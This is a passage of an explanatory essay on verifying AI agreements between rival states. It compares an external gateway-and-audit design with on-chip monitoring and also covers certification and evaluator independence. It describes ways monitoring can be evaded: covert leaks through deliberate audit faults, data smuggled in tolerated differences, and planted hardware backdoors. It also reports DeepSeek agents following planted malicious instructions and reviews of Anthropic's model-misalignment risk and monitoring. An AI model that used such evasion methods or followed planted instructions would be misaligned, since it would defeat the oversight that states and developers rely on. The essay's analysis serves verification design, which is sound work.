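The splitters are different because both parties depend on them. If a splitter could show the prover one signal and the verifier another, comparing the two would be useless. Both states therefore need to inspect the splitters, the one-way links, and the enclosures that stop anyone from running a cable around them.

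The simplest splitter is made of glass fibres fused together so that some light crosses from one to the other. It has no processor or memory, so nobody can program it to act on a secret trigger. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope, or replace it with a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

The receivers that turn light into bits are much more complicated and contain their own processors. Cankaya has each state use its own receivers and compare the results, so the two states don't have to agree that any receiver is clean.

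### What a deliberate fault could reveal

During an audit, the verifier's computer reads the prover's secrets. It cannot openly send them out, because its verdict has to match those of the other two computers. But it could deliberately give a wrong verdict, for example only if the prover's model was larger than a certain size. The three computers would then disagree, no result would leave the room, and the verifier would learn from the missing result that the model was above that size. Hidden bits in a nuclear sensor's signatures could similarly reveal a missile's location.

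The prover could not treat every fault as spying, because uncompromised computers fail too. Cankaya proposes that the two parties agree on how many faults to tolerate before starting an investigation. That number should be very low, because the verifier's computer could use faults to send information. If it could make any one of 1,000 audits fail, or none, it would have 1,001 possible signals, enough for almost ten bits. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter, because these computers handle customers' data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

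### How much random checks can rule out

The verifier can audit only a tiny share of the prover's work, but random sampling makes even a small number of audits informative. If a share p of all records violates the agreement, the chance that n random checks miss every violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If 1% of the records were violations, 300 checks would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing them all. A verifier who finds no violations in 300 checks can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the records are violations.

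| Random checks with no failures | Upper limit on the violating share at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The size of the data centre hardly affects these limits, so auditing a larger one does not require more checks. But a small share of a large data centre's workload can still be a lot of work. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 AI chips answer about 17 billion requests a day, and one per cent of that is 170 million.

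The table's figures also hold only if a check always detects a violation when it examines one. If checks detected only half of the violations they examined, 300 clean checks would give a limit of 2% instead of 1%. Some kinds of cheating also involve very few false records. If a prover divided its account of a training run into 10,000 steps and only one step was false, 300 checks would have a 3% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues would therefore run quick tests on every step and repeat a few steps in full.

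Because so few checks are needed, even a slow method could be useful. Cankaya's backup is to replace the audit room with zero-knowledge proofs, so that none of the verifier's computers would handle the prover's secrets. One system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds on a single AI chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 10,800 proofs a day, enough to limit the violating share to roughly 0.03%. Those 100 chips would be 0.05% of the data centre in Cankaya's example. The largest models would need more chips, and making the proofs reproduce an AI chip's exact arithmetic is still unsolved.

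### When the computers share a weakness

Using several computers in an audit helps only if one attack is unlikely to affect them all. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of controlling each of three computers. If these chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.1% chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of controlling all three.

Suppose there is also a 5% chance that a single cause, such as a backdoor in chip-design software that all their makers used, gives the attacker control of all three. The total risk is then 5% + (95% × 0.1%), or about 5.1%, which is roughly 50 times as high as before. A fourth computer would reduce the independent part to 0.01% but leave the total at about 5%.

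The risk is higher when the prover is the attacker, because it already controls one of the computers and needs to compromise only the other two. The risk is then 1% if those compromises are independent and about 6% with the shared cause. If the third party secretly works for the prover, the verifier has to rely entirely on its own computer.

These percentages are only illustrative, but shared causes of compromise are a realistic danger. The agencies behind Crypto AG also influenced many of its supposed competitors.

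For this reason, Cankaya wants the three computers to have different hardware, software and supply chains. That is hard to achieve because they must also produce identical answers, which is easier if they share software. SAFER PATH, an earlier prototype for comparing untrusted processors, used 30 identical cores on a single chip. This was a reasonable way to test the method, but a flaw in the core's design would have affected all 30. States would probably gain more from using separate design tools and factories than from adding another similar computer.

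### Repeating an AI model's work exactly

An audit can fail even if everybody is honest, because AI chips round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. A large model does billions of such additions, and a small difference can occasionally change a word in its answer.

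Research since 2025 has made this problem look easier. Cankaya found that results can be identical down to the last bit when the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests are the same. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces an AI chip's rounding on other hardware, and tested it on Qwen3 4B, a small language model. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that makes its much larger V4 model give repeatable results, reportedly with little loss of speed.

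Reproducing a chip's behaviour on different hardware may be slow. One expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating an AI chip takes about 10,000 times as long as running the real one. At that rate, a request that took ten seconds on the real chip would take about 28 hours to emulate. Cankaya's program imitates only the arithmetic, so it may be much faster, but Cankaya has not yet optimised it for speed.

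The gateway has had less testing. By June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had run only a simulation written in Python. It processed about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Engineers have already built faster hardware for most of the individual tasks, which makes this gap less worrying. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 specialised devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. But such systems normally have one owner whom everyone trusts to run them, and the harder test will be whether rival states can operate one together.

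Storing all the traffic seems affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 AI chips would produce at most about 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on hard drives costing around €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

### What the design does not solve

Cankaya and colleagues' design can monitor only data centres that the verifier knows about. A state could obey the agreement in every monitored building while training a prohibited model elsewhere. The states would therefore need a separate system for tracking AI chips, and they would have to trust that system too. The paper does not cover this problem.

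Training is also harder to monitor than answering customers' requests. A group of a few hundred chips can answer requests on its own, and everything that enters or leaves the group passes through the gateway. During a large training run, many such groups constantly exchange data. The states could put one gateway around the whole cluster, but they would see much less of the work inside. They could instead monitor the connections between the groups, but these carry far more data. Baker and colleagues estimate that recording all the traffic at one monitoring point inside a cluster could fill a one-terabyte drive in a tenth of a second to ten seconds.

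A cheating prover could also try to hide information in the small differences that an audit tolerates. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a prover could smuggle a terabyte out of a cluster of 200,000 chips this way in less than three days. That is enough for a large model. The calculation assumes that the prover controls every answer the cluster gives, which would be conspicuous for a company with real customers. The best remedy is exact repetition, because if the audit tolerates no differences, the prover can't hide information in them.

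Even a perfect audit system would sometimes report a mismatch because of a mistake or a broken part. If one honest record in 1,000 fails a check by accident, the verifier should expect about three failures in 3,000 checks and has only a 5% chance of seeing none. The 0.1% limit in the table would then rarely apply, since it requires a result with no failures. Hardware also fails often. Based on Meta's experience of training a large model, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected failures a day.

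The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated each of these failures as cheating, but excusing them all would let the prover disguise cheating as bad luck. Cankaya suggests measuring how often honest equipment fails before the agreement starts, and agreeing on a series of increasingly detailed investigations, but doesn't say what those investigations would involve. This is a serious gap, because each one would probably reveal more of the prover's secrets.

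Monitoring can deter cheating without detecting every violation if the punishment is severe enough. A state that has a 50% chance of being caught should not cheat if the punishment would do it more than twice as much harm as the good it expects to gain. This makes monitoring two states easier than defending against an ordinary hacker, who can try again after each failure. But deterrence works only if the other states are confident enough in the evidence to punish a powerful country.

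### The case for each approach

The best argument for Cankaya's approach is that it does not require solving a problem that nuclear laboratories have struggled with for decades. The states could add splitters and hashing devices to existing data centres, while FlexHEG would need new components and probably a new supply chain. Cankaya wants a system that states could install in weeks or months, which looks optimistic for a gateway that existed only in simulation in mid-2026. But ordinary optical parts should be easier to obtain than a chip that two rivals have jointly designed and inspected.

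FlexHEG's supporters can reply that Cankaya's design moves much of the difficulty from the chips to the buildings. Guards, cameras and sensors would have to ensure that the data centre had no other outside connections. The prover would also have to let computers trusted by its rival read its most valuable data, either in every monitored building or in a shared facility. FlexHEG would keep the monitoring next to the chip, where it can cover more of the work. The protection would also stay with the chip in countries with few inspectors.

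FlexHEG could also prevent violations, while Cankaya's audits would find them only afterwards. If every AI chip contained a guarantee processor, even a secret data centre might be unable to run a prohibited job. This is a major advantage if a single violation could be disastrous. But FlexHEG would not cover older chips, and a flaw in the guarantee processor could give an attacker power over all the new ones.

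The difference in the need for guards is smaller than it first seems, because FlexHEG would need many of the same inspectors until its enclosures had proved reliable. Aarne and Petrie do not expect the first enclosures to resist a state with unlimited access to them. They propose keeping a register of the chips and inspecting some at random, and also suggest cameras in data centres.

For two rivals that want to monitor a small number of known data centres soon, Cankaya's approach is more convincing, because neither state has to trust the other's claims about a chip. FlexHEG makes more sense as a longer-term project, especially if states want to control chips spread over many countries. The two approaches could also be combined. Baker and colleagues treat monitoring inside the chip and monitoring from outside it as separate layers that can back each other up. If states used both, a prover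 with a backdoor in the guarantee processor would have to make its false reports match the traffic recorded by the verifier's own device.

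## Who could certify the equipment

Even with Cankaya's design, both states have to accept a few parts, such as the optical splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures. With FlexHEG, they have to accept many more. Four kinds of certifier could decide whether these parts are sound: an agency in a neutral country, an international body with its own laboratories, national agencies that recognise one another's certificates, or the two states themselves, each testing the same device.

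| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can compel the evaluator | Who signs updates | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral country's agency | The treaty states, through fees | The neutral country's government | The agency | Neither state may use the device |
| International body | Member states, in agreed shares | No government legally, though several may try | The body | The members' governing board takes up the dispute |
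| Mutual recognition | Usually the maker | The government of the country that tests the device | The maker | The refusing state does not use the device, but others may |
| Parallel evaluation | Each state pays its own laboratory | Each government can compel only its own laboratory | Both states | Neither state installs the device |

The updates column gives the usual practice or the simplest rule, but a treaty could add both states' signatures to any of the four arrangements.

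### An outside certifier

A neutral agency would be quick to set up if it already had a skilled laboratory. But its staff would answer to their own government, and the Swiss intelligence service kept the truth about Crypto AG from ministers for 26 years. A small country may also depend on the United States for chips or on China for trade, and either power could use that dependence to influence the agency's verdict. If the agency approved a device that one state distrusted, that state would have to install it or break the agreement.

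The neutral country could more usefully provide a building where the two states' own experts would test the equipment. The host would need neither the results nor a signing key. Harack and colleagues consider a neutral location for their mutually verified data centre, and a laboratory could work in the same way.

An international body would depend less on any one government. The IAEA's member states share its costs, and its statute forbids staff to take instructions from governments. The agency has its own laboratories near Vienna and sends coded samples to laboratories in member countries, so the analysts do not know where they came from.

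A body that certifies AI equipment could go further and mix a few deliberately altered devices in with the ordinary ones. If a laboratory found 18 of 20 planted alterations, the states would have a rough idea of how reliable its approval was. Nobody has such a figure for Common Criteria laboratories. Harack and colleagues list this combination of transparent infrastructure and secret test content among their best practices for verification.

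The United Nations commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s is a discouraging precedent. The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that US intelligence had, without the commission's knowledge, hidden eavesdropping antennas in the relay stations that carried pictures from the commission's cameras. An international body ran the monitoring system, but one of its members had supplied the equipment.

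International bodies also struggle to overcome a refusal. A state can reject individual IAEA inspectors, as Iran did with several experienced ones in September 2023. The agency's board can report a state to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China each have a veto there, so the Council would probably not act on a finding against either of them.

### National certificates and parallel tests

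Mutual recognition is cheaper because one laboratory tests for everyone. It works well for properties such as electrical safety, where anyone who doubts a result can easily repeat the test. For a gateway that handles decrypted traffic, it would make each state rely on people its rival can command. The Common Criteria arrangement already lets members decline to recognize certificates in sensitive cases like this.

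Under parallel evaluation, each state receives the same design files and source code, chooses its own sample devices, and tests them in its own laboratory. The device goes into service only if both states accept it. A government could order its laboratory to lie, but the other state would be relying on its own laboratory.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties pursue a common goal independently, from collaboration, in which they work on it jointly. Parallel evaluation is mostly coordination, so it requires less contact between the two sets of experts.

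Their paper also describes a precedent, the Open Skies Treaty, under which states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carries only the agreed sensors, or may supply its own aircraft. In September 2018 the United States at first declined to certify a new Russian aircraft with digital cameras, then approved it within days. Even with these inspections, the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

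Parallel evaluation requires each state to have experts in every part of the device, so smaller members would have to rely on an ally's laboratory. A small international secretariat could store the design files, select the samples, guard sealed spares and record objections. For the United States and China, this combination looks more practical than the alternatives, because both have suitable laboratories and neither is likely to accept the other's verdict.

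### Inspecting 30 devices out of 1,000

Suppose a factory delivers 1,000 gateways, and each state picks 30 at random to take apart. If someone has altered 100 of the 1,000, the first device a state picks has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being clean. If it is clean, the second has an 899 in 999 chance, and so on. Multiplying these chances gives about a 4% chance that all 30 are clean, so the state has about a 96% chance of picking at least one altered device.

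| Altered devices out of 1,000 | Chance that a sample of 30 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 96% |
| 50 | 79% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 3% |

The sample protects well against widespread tampering but badly against a few altered devices. A state would have to destroy about 260 devices to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of ten altered ones, and 950 if only one were altered.

The two states destroy 60 devices between them, but each can rely only on its own 30, because the other might hide what it found. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every alteration they examine. If they recognised only half, the chance of finding at least one of 100 altered devices would fall from 96% to about 79%.

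Installing the remaining devices in random places would hinder an outside spy but help much less against a cheating prover. A prover that knew which gateway was faulty could wait to see where it was installed and then run its secret work there.

None of this would reveal a backdoor in the shared design, because all 1,000 devices would contain it and match the design files. The states therefore have to examine the design itself separately for weaknesses.

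### A weakness planted during joint design

The states could design the device together, so that each understood it fully. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that cooperation can let a participant place backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure. An engineer could contribute a subtly faulty circuit, or argue for a harmful design choice on plausible technical grounds, as the NSA's representatives may have done with Dual EC.

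Having the designers justify every choice, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, would help, especially if the team removed anything its proposer could not explain. The states could also agree only on the specification and each build its own version. A flaw that one state's engineers put into its version would not affect the other's, although a flaw in the specification would affect both.

Joint design could also reveal secrets. An examiner who objected to a circuit might have to explain an attack that only their own intelligence service knew about. Simple equipment reduces this problem. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues note that early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

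Despite these risks, they conclude that AI verification research may be one of the more suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on. This seems right for general methods and prototypes, but each state would still want its own people to repeat the work for the device that goes into service.

### What a veto costs

Letting every state refuse a device increases the chance of catching a real flaw, but also the chance of rejecting a good device. Suppose each state's laboratory independently has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. With two states, there is a 51% chance that at least one finds the flaw and a 10% chance of a false alarm. With ten states, these rise to 97% and 40%. The improvement in detection would be smaller in practice, because laboratories that use similar methods tend to miss the same flaws.

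Some false alarms might be deliberate. A state could reject one device after another to avoid being monitored, or accuse its rival of sabotage for political reasons. The owner of a data centre gains by refusing every gateway if the data centre may run without one in the meantime, but if it has to stay switched off, the rival gains by refusing.

The states could reduce both temptations by keeping the last accepted version in service for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, while they investigate. If they could not agree by then, both would have to disconnect the same type of device and reduce their computing by the same proportion. A state that obstructed agreement would then lose computing capacity too. But the loss would still hurt one state more if it depended more on its monitored data centres, and the faulty device might leak secrets during the investigation.

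A state with a veto can still hide the flaws it finds. If US examiners discovered a flaw that let them read Chinese traffic, they might approve the device and exploit the flaw, even though US gateways had the same flaw. China would then depend on its own examiners to find it.

### Settling a disputed finding

Some findings are easy to check. Suppose Chinese examiners report that the gateway stops hashing after it receives a particular packet. They could hand over the packet, and both teams could send it to a sealed spare gateway. If the spare also stops hashing, the device needs repair, whoever caused the fault.

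A change to a single device is much harder to confirm. If American examiners find an extra circuit in one of their 30 gateways, the other devices may all be clean, and China could claim that the Americans added the circuit themselves. Observers from both states would have to watch the gateway from the moment it is selected and make their own images as the examiners remove each layer. The American examiners could do the rest of their analysis in private, without revealing every method they use.

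A dispute procedure should also separate the need for repair from the question of blame. An accidental flaw can look exactly like a deliberate one, so an investigation into motive might never end. The treaty could require the designer to explain or remove any suspicious feature within a set time, without either state having to prove sabotage.

A state may sometimes have evidence it cannot share, perhaps from a spy in the factory. The treaty could let each state refuse a few parts a year without giving reasons, much as lawyers in some countries can reject a few jurors without explanation. Each refusal would require both states to switch to a substitute part they had already approved. The limit would stop a state from using secret evidence as an excuse for endless delay.

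### How independent are AI evaluators now?

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published a comparison of American AI models with three from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When the evaluators used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

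Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, said the evaluation showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, a developer of open AI models, replied that the evaluation contained no evidence of backdoors or spying and presented ordinary weaknesses as a national threat.

Hartford is right that being easy to manipulate is different from containing a backdoor, but this does not make the measurements wrong. DeepSeek had published its models for anyone to download, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat the tests on the same models. Parallel evaluation would give rivals a similar chance to repeat tests on monitoring equipment. Governments should probably also keep ministers who promote domestic products away from the announcement of results.

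Private evaluators depend on the companies they examine for information. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, or acting against their developers' intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with the claim as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

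The three reviewers had read a fuller version of Anthropic's report than the public one. The examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring of its models, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the published evidence suggested, but did not reverse their overall conclusion. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers relied entirely on the company's own report.

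Anthropic has since given METR more access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators now have access similar to an employee's and can publish their findings without a company veto. But Anthropic can still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers.

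The public and private versions also differed in what they disclosed about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report put the increase at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was compatible with these figures but more reassuring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

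Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is still not independent, because some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority. METR's harsh verdict in October, when Anthropic still had a veto, suggests that these ties do not prevent it from criticizing. The objection about authority is stronger, since an evaluator with no legal right to stay can lose its access after an unwelcome finding.

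A better evaluator would solve only part of the problem. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. A monitoring device is easier to judge because the states can write down what it should do. But a rival state would not accept a favourable verdict if the other side had removed the evidence. Parallel evaluation would give the rival state its own evidence.

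### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have only begun to discuss AI risks. At a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The two match closely, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

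The September summit produced no binding agreement on AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying there were "no specific new AI developments".

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting.

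According to the US government, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. The understanding would extend a narrower commitment the US and Chinese leaders made in November 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

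The published accounts of these talks mention no limit on training or computing power, no inspections and no shared monitoring equipment, so a certifier would have no agreed specification to test a device against. The incident channel might eventually carry reports of a suspected backdoor, but Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.
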